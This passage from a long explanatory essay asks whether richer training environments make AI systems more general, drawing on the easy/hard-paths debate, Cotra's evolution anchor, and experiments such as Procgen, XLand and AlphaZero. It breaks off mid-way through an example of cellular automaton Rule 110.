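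Surroundings also affect test scores among children who have not suffered such neglect. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Cleverer children tend to stay at school longer, so the analysis included only studies that had some way of separating the effect of schooling from earlier ability. An extra year of school added about 1.2 IQ points in studies that took account of an earlier test score, about 2.1 where a change in the law had kept children at school longer, and about 5.2 where researchers compared children born on either side of the school-entry cut-off date. The overall average was 3.4 points.

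Nobody knows whether these gains add up year after year. If they did, twelve years of school would add about 41 points, which is hard to believe. It is also unclear which abilities improve. In a 2015 study of older people in Scotland, Ritchie and two colleagues found that schooling was associated with better performance on particular skills rather than with higher general ability. School may therefore teach people many of the things that intelligence tests measure without changing how well they would learn something quite different.

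### Why harm from deprivation proves less than it seems to

In 1987 the neuroscientist William Greenough and two colleagues distinguished two kinds of brain development, which helps explain these results. "Experience-expectant" development relies on input that nearly every member of the species has always received, such as light, moving shapes or a parent's attention. "Experience-dependent" development stores information that an individual happens to encounter, such as the layout of a cage or the words of a language.

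A kitten that spends its first few months with one eye closed will see very badly with that eye for the rest of its life, although the eye itself is healthy. The visual part of its brain needed signals from both eyes to wire itself correctly. This does not show that unusually rich surroundings would improve a normal kitten's sight. The brain needs the expected input, which is usually quite plain. The Romanian children seem to have lacked something similarly basic, since an ordinary family was enough to help them.

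Input that makes one learner intelligent will not necessarily do the same for another. Around 1950, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were a human child. After years of coaching, she could say about four words. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, and another chimpanzee, Washoe, later learned more than a hundred signs. But even after people had signed to her for years, Washoe did not hold conversations as a deaf child of the same age would.

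Evidence from single lifetimes therefore supports a modest version of the production claim. Very poor surroundings can prevent a brain from developing properly, and schooling can raise test scores somewhat, but in both cases evolution had already supplied a capable learner. A network with random settings has no such head start, so its developers need to know what kind of surroundings could produce the learner itself.

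### Easy paths and hard paths

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out two possible answers in 2020. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments would push a learning system towards general intelligence. The hard paths hypothesis is that few would, and that in most environments a system would develop narrow skills and not progress beyond them. Both hypotheses assume training methods roughly like today's, which start a system with little built-in knowledge and improve it in small steps.

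General intelligence can be hard to evolve even where it would be extremely useful, because each small step has to bring some benefit of its own. With language, for example, there is little benefit in being able to put complicated thoughts into sounds before anyone can understand them, or in being able to understand such sounds before anyone makes them. One of Ngo's readers suggested that problems of this kind may be why evolution took so long to produce people. The reader added that an AI would not face the language problem, because human language already exists, and Ngo agreed.

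Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of AI. Researchers once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and some had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. In each case they got a program that was superb at the game and could do nothing else. Ngo said this happened because neural networks become very good at exactly what their training rewards, and training on Go rewards only skill at Go. He added that anyone who now believes they have found a task that requires general intelligence should ask why they are in a better position than those researchers were.

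The example of Go is good evidence that a difficult task need not produce a general mind. It is weaker evidence that paths to such a mind are hard in general, because Go's rules offer great complexity but the game has hardly any of the other features of a rich environment. One could accept everything Ngo wrote about games and still expect a world with more variety, more agents and lasting consequences to be better at producing general intelligence.

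### The selection effect

Ngo thought the evolution of human intelligence was a poor argument against hard paths, the view that environments suited to producing intelligence are rare. The argument is that nobody designed the African savannah to produce intelligence, yet it produced people, so suitable environments can't be so rare. Ngo replied that people could only ever have found themselves on a planet where intelligence arose, so they would make the same observation whether such planets were common or almost non-existent.

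In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) contrast a universe in which most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Every civilisation in either universe finds that evolution produced its ancestors. Whether this fact is evidence of how easily intelligence evolves depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence, which they illustrate with a coin toss.

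In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so you should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories with more people in them. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

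The self-indication assumption, applied to planets, makes the easy universe about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, because the easy universe contains so many more observers like us. Even evidence favoring the hard universe by a trillion trillion to one would barely change this conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to concluding so much from almost no observation, and the objection seems fair. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we can infer nothing from our existence about which universe we are in, so we need evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

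Shulman and Bostrom find evidence about how intelligence evolves by looking at animals outside our own line of descent. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they need not share a planet with other intelligent animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately, after their lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively.

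These animals live on reefs, in woods and on grassland, and their bodies are as different as their habitats. So learning, memory and tool use do not seem to require one special environment. This is evidence that intelligence can evolve easily, at least up to the level of a crow. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this evidence has limits. The wormlike ancestor may have had some rare feature that all its clever descendants needed, and an octopus brain may work in a way that would prevent it from ever evolving into anything like a human one. Most importantly, no other species has independently reached the human level, so the comparison provides no evidence about the final stage of that evolution.

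In a thought experiment by Ngo, a species of animal is given as many neurons as a human, with no increase in the brain's size or weight and no need for extra food. Its body must stay the same, but its brain can keep evolving for a hundred million years without human interference. Ngo expected almost any species to gain new mental skills that were useful in its own habitat, but he doubted that most would ever do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary for language to be of much use. Others have no limb that could handle complicated tools, and some would soon dominate their rivals and have no need to become cleverer.

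If Ngo is right, an animal's surroundings matter a great deal, and so does the body it uses to interact with them. He listed features of human ancestors' lives that may have helped, including large groups, hunting together, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and the need to detect cheats. If all of these had to occur together, designers would have trouble reproducing them. But this is a thought experiment, and Ngo is guessing at the result. He also admitted that it does not fully escape the selection effect, since other animals share much of our ancestry. They would also benefit from any luck in that ancestry, which a designer could not count on having.

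### What GPT-3 did to the argument

One reader objected that environments were not what held AI back. Go had not been hard to solve because researchers lacked a program that implemented its rules, and they still had plenty of Atari games that their agents could not master. Ngo replied that the relevant question was whether different environments would have led to faster progress towards general intelligence. He asked people to imagine that researchers suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they would not know what to train their systems on, environments would soon become the bottleneck. He conceded that the case was weaker for the present than for the coming decades.

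The more damaging objection concerned GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released a few months earlier. It was trained only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. Rohin Shah, who summarised Ngo's essay in his *Alignment Newsletter*, had long found hard paths plausible, but he took GPT-3's generality as a sign that designing the environment might not be so difficult. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had moved him in that direction, but he still suspected that training on language alone would not produce real reasoning, just as training on chess had not.

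Another reader agreed that GPT-3 could not reason but blamed its internal design, arguing that a better kind of network could become generally intelligent by learning from the same text. Ngo thought that if a powerful learner does well on a task without reasoning, the task probably does not require reasoning, and a different learner would find the same shortcut.

Later models count against both of them. Developers have kept much the same kind of network, and newer versions can work through long problems in mathematics and programming. GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games are hard to describe as narrow skill. This is strong evidence against the strongest version of hard paths, which holds that almost no environment people could build would work. But developers got these results by combining text prediction with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and in replicas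 of workplaces. Building such environments has become a large field of research, and on that point Ngo's forecast looks better than his critics allowed.

Text is also an unusual environment, since intelligent people wrote it. The path to intelligence may be easy for a learner that starts with a civilisation's written record but still very hard for one that starts in a world where nobody has ever thought.

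### What it would cost to repeat evolution

A harder route would be to let intelligence evolve on a computer as it did on Earth. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an influential report on when developers would be able to afford an AI with effects as great as those of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation this would take by comparing training with several biological processes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the report's headline forecast, a date around the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible" because it is too late. But one of her comparisons, the evolution anchor, is still relevant here because people have used it as an upper limit on the computation needed to produce intelligence from scratch.

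The evolution anchor is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Cotra multiplied three rough numbers:

- Evolution with neurons has lasted about 10¹⁶ seconds, which is several hundred million years.
- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time.
- The average animal's nervous system did about 10⁴ FLOP per second, like that of a nematode, a tiny worm.

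The product is 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP. Worms account for most of this because there are so many of them. At 10⁴ FLOP per second each, 10²¹ worms do 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ each do slightly less, 7 × 10²⁴, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP, which the world's animals do in a hundredth of a second by Cotra's estimate.

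Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast and expected developers could do better than natural selection. Evolution is not directed at intelligence, and much of it involves other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom had made the same point eight years earlier. They thought avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that nobody had a good way to tell which.

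Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the sum counts neurons but leaves out the world around them. Neurons fire in response to inputs, which a simulation also has to calculate. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player, and a simulated worm likewise needs soil, moisture, bacteria to eat and other worms.

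How much this adds depends almost entirely on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere's lower example is the computer game Minecraft, which runs on hardware that can do about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) calculates that running it for the whole of evolution would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a negligible addition, one part in 20 trillion of Cotra's total. But a Minecraft world holds only a handful of players, while Cotra's total is for 10²¹ animals.

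A commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* divided the computation for a simulated environment over the Earth's whole surface. Suppose the environment gets 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, or 40% of what the brains use. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre gets roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. A plot ten metres by ten gets about 10¹², as much as a good graphics card, which the commenter thought was probably enough for a detailed physical simulation.

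Dividing the same budget among the worms gives each only a few thousand FLOP per second, hardly enough to draw a single picture. Giving every worm even a modest graphics card of 10¹¹ FLOP per second would take 10¹¹ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴⁸ FLOP. At the extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt cite a blogger who proposed simulating every atom. Ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover all other life and its surroundings, come to 10⁶⁰ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. This allows one operation per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is much too low.

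| Environment in the simulation | FLOP for the environment | Compared with 10⁴¹ for the brains |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10²⁷ | Negligible |
| A graphics card for every plot of 10 by 10 metres | 4 × 10⁴⁰ | 40% as much |
| A modest graphics card for every worm | 10⁴⁸ | Ten million times as much |
| Every atom | 10⁶⁰ | 10¹⁹ times as much |

Cotra judged that training environments would probably need little computation compared with the model. Supplying text takes almost none, and she believed that running a video game took about as much computation as running the agents that played it. Her judgment is reasonable for the kinds of training that developers use now, but it is harder to defend for a simulation of evolution, which is meant to let intelligence arise in a world without human text.

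The calculation also assumes that one attempt would succeed. If the Earth was unusually lucky, developers might have to simulate many planets to get one intelligent species. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil that this could increase the computation required by up to six orders of magnitude. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard universe, the extra computation would be beyond any computer. Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin*, doubts that the anchor can serve as an upper limit, because nobody knows how to specify a range of possible brain designs that both contains a general intelligence and is small enough to search.

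Shulman and Bostrom thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be a close copy of nature. Evolution already had a physically realistic world, whereas a designer must spend computation on every detail and could leave out whatever does not encourage abstract reasoning. They suggested that an artificial world that rewarded such reasoning directly might be far more efficient. If so, the bottom rows of the table are irrelevant, and simulating the environment may take less computation than simulating the brains.

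Ahuja and Schmidt originally spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence would evolve, then gave up. They realised that even a good answer would undermine the anchor, which was meant to be based on what evolution actually took, not on a guess about what would have been enough. We can calculate how much computation any given level of detail requires, but to choose a row of the table we need to know how much detail intelligence needs.

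## Do richer training environments produce more general machines?

Researchers can study how much detail intelligence needs from an environment by training agents in different environments and comparing how they do somewhere new. The simplest comparison is between agents trained on many mazes and agents trained on a few. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2019 with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. It trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, then tested them on levels they had never seen. Agents trained on only a few hundred levels tended to do well on those levels and much worse on new ones. In some games, the gap closed only after about 10,000 training levels.

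Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so an agent with more levels spent less time on each. The improvement therefore came from variety, not extra training. This supports the production claim, but only for new levels of a familiar game. An agent that practised on 10,000 levels of one Procgen game learned nothing about the rules of the other 15.

### Objects, viewpoints and movement

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, looked at other features of an environment. They trained an agent in a simulated room to follow written instructions such as "find a toothbrush" or "lift a pencil". The agent could then lift, with almost perfect accuracy, objects it had only been trained to find.

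The word "not" was harder. The agent faced two objects and had to follow an instruction such as finding the one that was not a box. After practising "not" with six objects, it was right only 40% of the time with new ones, which is worse than guessing. It tended to go to the object it was told to avoid. Its accuracy rose to 60% with 40 practice objects and 78% with 100. Hill and colleagues point out that larger training sets usually help neural networks, so this result alone is not evidence that variety has a special effect.

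Hill and colleagues then compared the three-dimensional room with a flat grid seen from above. In both worlds, the agent learned to put three objects on a bed and to pick up seven others, and then had to put those seven on the bed too. It succeeded 63% of the time in the room and 40% in the grid. The grid agent's success rate rose to 60% when it saw the grid through a small window that moved with it, although the picture was as crude as before. Sensory detail therefore seems to explain little of the gap. Hill and colleagues suggest that the window helped because the agent always appeared in the same place in it. For this task at least, Beattie and colleagues were roughly right that a two-dimensional world loses little. However, each condition had only five trained agents.

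In another test, a network had to pick out an object by colour and shape from a single still picture. It was right 80% of the time with new combinations, while an agent that could walk around the objects was right every time. This resembles the experiment in which one kitten walked and another rode in a gondola, but the test had no equivalent of the riding kitten, because no network received the moving agent's views without controlling them. The test therefore can't separate the effect of acting from the effect of seeing more. Hill and colleagues attribute the agent's better result to its greater variety of views.

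### Opponents and very large sets of tasks

Other agents can supply some of an environment's complexity, so a designer does not have to build it all in. In 2019 OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the barricades on ramps, so the hiders began to lock the ramps in place before hiding. Later the seekers found a way to ride on top of a box, which the researchers had not known was possible. The rules stayed the same over hundreds of millions of games, and each new problem came from the other team.

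The researchers also tested whether these skills transferred to other tasks. They trained the agents further on five new tasks that involved counting, memory or building. The agents did better than agents starting from scratch on three of them. Hide-and-seek had therefore produced some transferable skill, but much less than the agents' ingenuity in the game might suggest.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) had other players and far more variety. A program generated the landscapes and the goals, and the final agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They could make reasonable attempts at games they had not trained on, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But they had also trained for 200 billion steps on tasks that the system kept adjusting to suit them, so it is hard to tell how much the variety contributed. In 2023 DeepMind's AdA, an agent with a memory, learned to work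 out unfamiliar tasks of this kind within a few tries. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million. That comparison is closer to a test of variety, though all the tasks had the same underlying physics.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that an agent eventually exhausts even an enormous set of generated tasks. A simulator with fixed settings offers only the experiences its designers made possible, and an agent learns nothing more from a task it has mastered. They think an agent will keep becoming more general only if it or its developers keep searching for new environments at the edge of its abilities.

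Jiang and colleagues also give a usable definition of "more general". For a given set of tasks, model A is more general than model B if A reaches a passing standard on more of them and does at least as well as B on every task B passes. This definition avoids Legg and Hutter's problem of how to weight tasks, because it does not rank two models when each passes a task the other fails. But Jiang and colleagues' argument assumes that an agent keeps its old skills as it learns new ones, which is not a safe assumption for language models.

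### A large world with no set goals

In all of these experiments, somebody decided what counted as success. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute set no goal or reward in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). They let small neural networks evolve in grid worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares. Each agent needs water, energy and "biomass", a material it must gather before it can reproduce. A child's network is a copy of its parent's with small random changes. Agents that gather well have more children, so their traits spread.

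The world never resets, so it has the lasting consequences that most training environments lack. In a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other, early agents wander onto dry land, fail to find their way back and die of thirst. Their biomass stays where they died, so over many generations most of the food moves from the sea to the land, and the population in the water starves.

Some populations escaped this by evolving to travel inland for food and return to the sea to drink. The researchers called this "mining" and counted it whenever the uneaten biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each world size four times with agents that had a built-in compass and four times with agents that did not, for up to two million steps per run.

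| Grid | Starting population | Runs with mining, compass | Runs with mining, no compass | Extinctions, compass | Extinctions, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
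| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Larger worlds clearly did better, but they also held more agents. The largest world began with 256 times as many as the smallest, which allowed far more mutations in the same time. Bejjani and colleagues attribute their result to population size, because a large population is less likely to die out by bad luck and explores more possible behaviours. The benefit of a larger world therefore seems to come more from extra training than from a richer environment.

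The compass seems to have mattered more than the size of the world. In a further 192 runs, populations in the 512-wide world began mining at about six times the rate of those in the 128-wide world, which had a sixteenth of the area. A compass multiplied the rate by about 35, although this estimate is rough and the true figure could be anywhere from 14 to 89.

Sight helped too, and it helped more in larger worlds. In an all-sea world where agents could attack each other, seeing the surrounding seven-by-seven patch raised the average population from about 850 to 1,090 on the 128-wide grid and from about 22,800 to 63,200 on the 1,024-wide grid. An agent that can see food may gain more from a large world because there is more worth finding.

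None of this shows that the agents became general. Their networks had no memory and only 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a language model. Mining also evolved more reliably on an island, where walking due east or west always leads to water, than around a lake, where no such rule works. This suggests that the agents evolved a simple habit rather than a sense of geography. Testing generality would have required moving evolved agents to an unfamiliar world, which the main experiments did not do.

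Aaron Walsman, who led the work, does not present it as a way to build useful AI soon. In John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, he asks what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus, and whether that would need an enormous world or a small, well-designed one. "We don't know yet," he says. Shulman and Bostrom leaned towards the small, well-designed world.

### Which training helps a language model elsewhere?

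The question is different for language models, because they can already do many things before they train in an environment. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model from Meta with reinforcement learning in one of four text-based domains and tested it in the other three. In WebShop, the model looks for a product in a simulated online shop. In Sokoban, a puzzle, it has to push a box across a grid without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld it does household chores, and in SciWorld it does laboratory experiments.

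Training raised the model's success rate in its own domain by between 20 and 61 percentage points. In the other domains, the success rate fell every time:

| Domain used for training | Characters in an average state | Steps in an average attempt | Average change in the other three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
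| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

The last column averages the published success rates over a different set of three domains in each row, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper also gives two values for the ALFWorld-trained model's performance on WebShop, and the table uses the higher one. None of the four models became more general by Jiang and colleagues' definition, because each lost some of its earlier abilities. The experiment measures how well training in different environments preserves the generality the model already had.

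Liu and colleagues concluded that a training environment preserves more of a machine's generality when its states contain a lot of information and reaching its goal takes a lot of planning. They measured information by the length of the text describing a state, and planning by the number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. Realism did not help. ALFWorld was the worst domain to train on, even though its household chores are closer to daily life than an abstract box puzzle is.

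With only two properties and four domains, many other explanations are possible, and the researchers call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Their measure of information is also questionable. They described Sokoban by listing the coordinates of every wall and object, because the model could not learn from the more compact grid used in earlier work. The list is longer than the grid but describes the same puzzle, so Sokoban's high information score may depend more on how they described it than on the game itself.

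The researchers tried to separate the effect of the environment from the amount of training. They trained all four models for 150 rounds. The ALFWorld model had improved most in its own domain and lost most in the others, possibly because a model that learns more also forgets more. To test this, they doubled the training on Sokoban, which raised the model's gain there from about 36 points to 68. It still did better in other domains than the models trained on WebShop and ALFWorld. But the same number of rounds is not quite the same amount of training, because longer states and attempts give a model more text to learn from in each round.

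Their best evidence comes from changing one domain at a time. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the states in half of the training attempts, without changing the task. This improved the total success rate across the other domains by 7% after training on ALFWorld, 6% after Sokoban and 33% after WebShop. In one case the model finished above its starting point, succeeding at 26% of household tasks after training on the more cluttered version of WebShop, compared with 22% before any of this training and 17% after the ordinary version.

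Added sensory detail can help even when it carries no information about the task, because practice in ignoring the paint on the walls of one maze may be useful in the next. This kind of richness is also easy to add, since nobody has to invent new rules.

How much training in one environment damages a model's other skills also depends partly on what the model learned earlier. Some versions of the model had first imitated examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. When these versions were then trained on Sokoban, their success rate at WebShop fell only from 38% to 34%, while the rate for versions without the examples fell from 34% to 15%. The examples did not cover Sokoban, and they did not protect the model's skill at it. After the models were trained on WebShop, success at Sokoban fell from 14% to 9% in the versions with the examples and stayed at about 13% in the versions without them.

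### More attempts, more tasks and more worlds

People call several different things "scaling up" an environment. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three of them, and the two-room maze with a key and a door can illustrate all three:

- **More attempts:** the agent plays the same maze with the same goal many more times.
- **More tasks:** the rules stay fixed, but the agent gets new goals, limits or starting positions, such as fetching the key without crossing the middle of the room.
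- **More worlds:** the rules themselves change. Keys may break after one use, the buttons may do different things, or the agent may hear the door instead of seeing it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to cope with unfamiliar rules only by training in more worlds. More attempts and more tasks improve its performance under the rules it knows, but a single fixed strategy may be enough for that. When the rules keep changing, the agent has to work out which ones apply and adjust. The argument is plausible, but their position paper does not test it experimentally.

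The distinction helps sort the earlier results. New levels of a Procgen game mostly count as more tasks, because the layout changes while the rules stay the same. Most of XLand's 700,000 games also count as more tasks. In the Kempner Institute's work, the different grid sizes mainly gave evolution more attempts. Liu and colleagues used domains with different rules but trained each model on only one, so they did not test the benefit of training on many worlds either.

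Some cases are hard to classify as either new worlds or new tasks in the same world. Suppose the key turns clockwise in half of the mazes and anticlockwise in the other half. One designer may describe these as two worlds with different rules, while another may describe them as one world with a hidden switch set at the start of each episode, so that the mazes are only more tasks. Zhang and colleagues try to settle such cases by what the designer has produced. They count a reusable environment with new rules as a new world, but not a set of goals or a collection of recorded attempts. This rule is workable for sorting papers, but the agent's experience is the same under either description.

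### What a general agent must know about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have a predictive model of its world, so it cannot rely on habits alone. This limits an argument the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in 1991, that a robot can react to what is in front of it without predicting anything because the world is its own best model.

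The phrase "world model" has many uses, including for programs that generate video, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". In the theorem it has a narrow sense. A world model is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a particular next state. The theorem states that anyone who knows how the agent would act for every goal can calculate these estimates, and that they will be close to the truth. It relies on the following assumptions:

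- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two possible actions and can eventually get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the key and then the door, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

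The error in each estimate is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a stiff lock opens on 80% of tries, and δ is 0.1, so the agent always has at least 90% of the best possible chance of reaching its goal. The estimate for the lock will be within about 0.06 of the true value if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and within about 0.006 if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. The bound also shrinks as δ falls, so a more reliable agent must have a more accurate model.

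The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a perfect agent must try the lock ten times, returning to the starting position after each try. It can choose between two goals: the lock opens more than r times, or it opens r times or fewer. When r is 7, the agent should bet on "more", which happens 68% of the time. When r is 8, it should bet on "8 or fewer", which happens 62% of the time. An observer who sees the agent change its bet at 8 can infer that the lock's chance of opening on each try is between roughly 74% and 84%. More tries narrow this range, and the same method works for every action in every state.

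An agent's choices reveal less when its goals take only one step. An agent choosing between two levers needs to know only which one opens a door more often. It will make the same choice whether the levers work 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not contain a world model if it pursues only one-step goals.

They also tried the method on an agent trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model from the agent's choices, and the average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents less capable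 than the original theorem requires.

The proof shows that no set of habits can get every bet on how often a lock will open right without also containing the probabilities. One could object that this is unsurprising and comes mostly from the choice of goals, since betting correctly on the lock is very close to answering a question about probability. But a fully general agent would have to handle these bets along with its other goals.

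The theorem does not explain how such an agent comes about. It applies equally to agents that learned by trial and error, evolved or were written by hand, so it does not favour any kind of training environment. It also shows only that the agent contains the information in the model, not that it uses the model to plan. The model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that can reach every goal in a world of 20 states must know how those states work, but it may know nothing else.

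Richens and colleagues think the result may count against the need for rich surroundings. Some biologists have proposed that planning and social understanding evolved because food was uncertain or because groups were complicated. In the proof, a single agent only has to make simple either-or journeys, yet even these require a world model, which can support many of the same abilities. This removes one reason for thinking that a complicated world is necessary. But an animal also needs to learn the right things about its world, and it would not learn much about its rivals by modeling an empty field well.

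Richens and colleagues also combine the theorem with an earlier result to show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changed environments than to reach new goals in the same one. Suppose a lamp in the maze lights up whenever the door is unlocked. The agent can reach any goal in this maze without knowing whether the lamp unlocks the door or the door switches on the lamp, but once someone removes the bulb, it has to know which. Practice on new goals in the original maze might never teach it the difference, so Zhang and colleagues have some theoretical support for treating new worlds as a separate kind of training.

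### Is there a scaling law for environments?

Developers of language models rely on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model's errors will fall if it gets more text, more computing power or more adjustable numbers. A similar law for environments would predict how much more general an agent would become if it trained in twice as many environments. Nobody had established one by May 2026, when Li and colleagues listed environment scaling laws as a subject for future research.

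It is unclear what researchers would count to establish such a law. They can count words of text, but a thousand mazes that differ only in colour are not a thousand times as rich as one. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to measure how different two environments are. They imagine a set of test agents acting in both, and take the largest difference any agent would produce between the two records of observations, actions and results. If no agent in the set could tell the environments apart, the difference is zero. This sensibly ignores differences in hidden code, but it would count a red maze and a blue one as different, because an agent can see the colour. The measure therefore does not show how much an agent would learn from having both environments.

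A convincing experiment would keep the total amount of practice fixed, vary the number of worlds with different rules, and test the agents under rules that none of them had encountered. Procgen did this for levels within a game, and the number of levels an agent needed to handle new ones varied widely between games that look about equally simple. If the same is true of worlds with different rules, there may be no single formula for all environments.

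## How much can be learned in simple worlds such as games and puzzles?

Most of the experiments so far looked for gains from richer environments. A simple world may also be enough if the learner can practise in it for long enough. The best-known evidence is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero started with the rules of a board game and no examples of human play, and it learned by playing against itself.

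AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, so its opponent is always at its own level. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search then follows the promising moves further ahead, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first estimate. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its move estimates closer to the search's results and its predictions of the winner closer to the game's outcome. The improved network then makes the next search better.

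After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Critics said the match conditions put Stockfish at a disadvantage, but AlphaZero also won a much longer match that DeepMind reported a year later. Using the same training method, AlphaZero also beat a leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, and DeepMind's own earlier program for Go.

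*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong, though only its learning method was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess could not play shogi or plan a journey. This pattern led Ngo to the hard paths hypothesis.

AlphaZero's network started from random weights, so its skill must have come from the games, but that skill did not transfer to anything else. In more recent experiments, language models that play games do get better at other things, but they start with much knowledge from human text, which makes it hard to tell where the improvement comes from. A third group of experiments uses worlds even simpler than chess. Most of these experiments start from random weights and test whether what is learned transfers.

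### A world made of ones and zeros

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is just a list of eight outputs, and there are 256 possible rules. This is Rule 110:

| Left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
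|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs, read as a binary number, give the rule its name. If the first row contains a single 1, and every cell beyond the edges counts as 0, the automaton produces these rows:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
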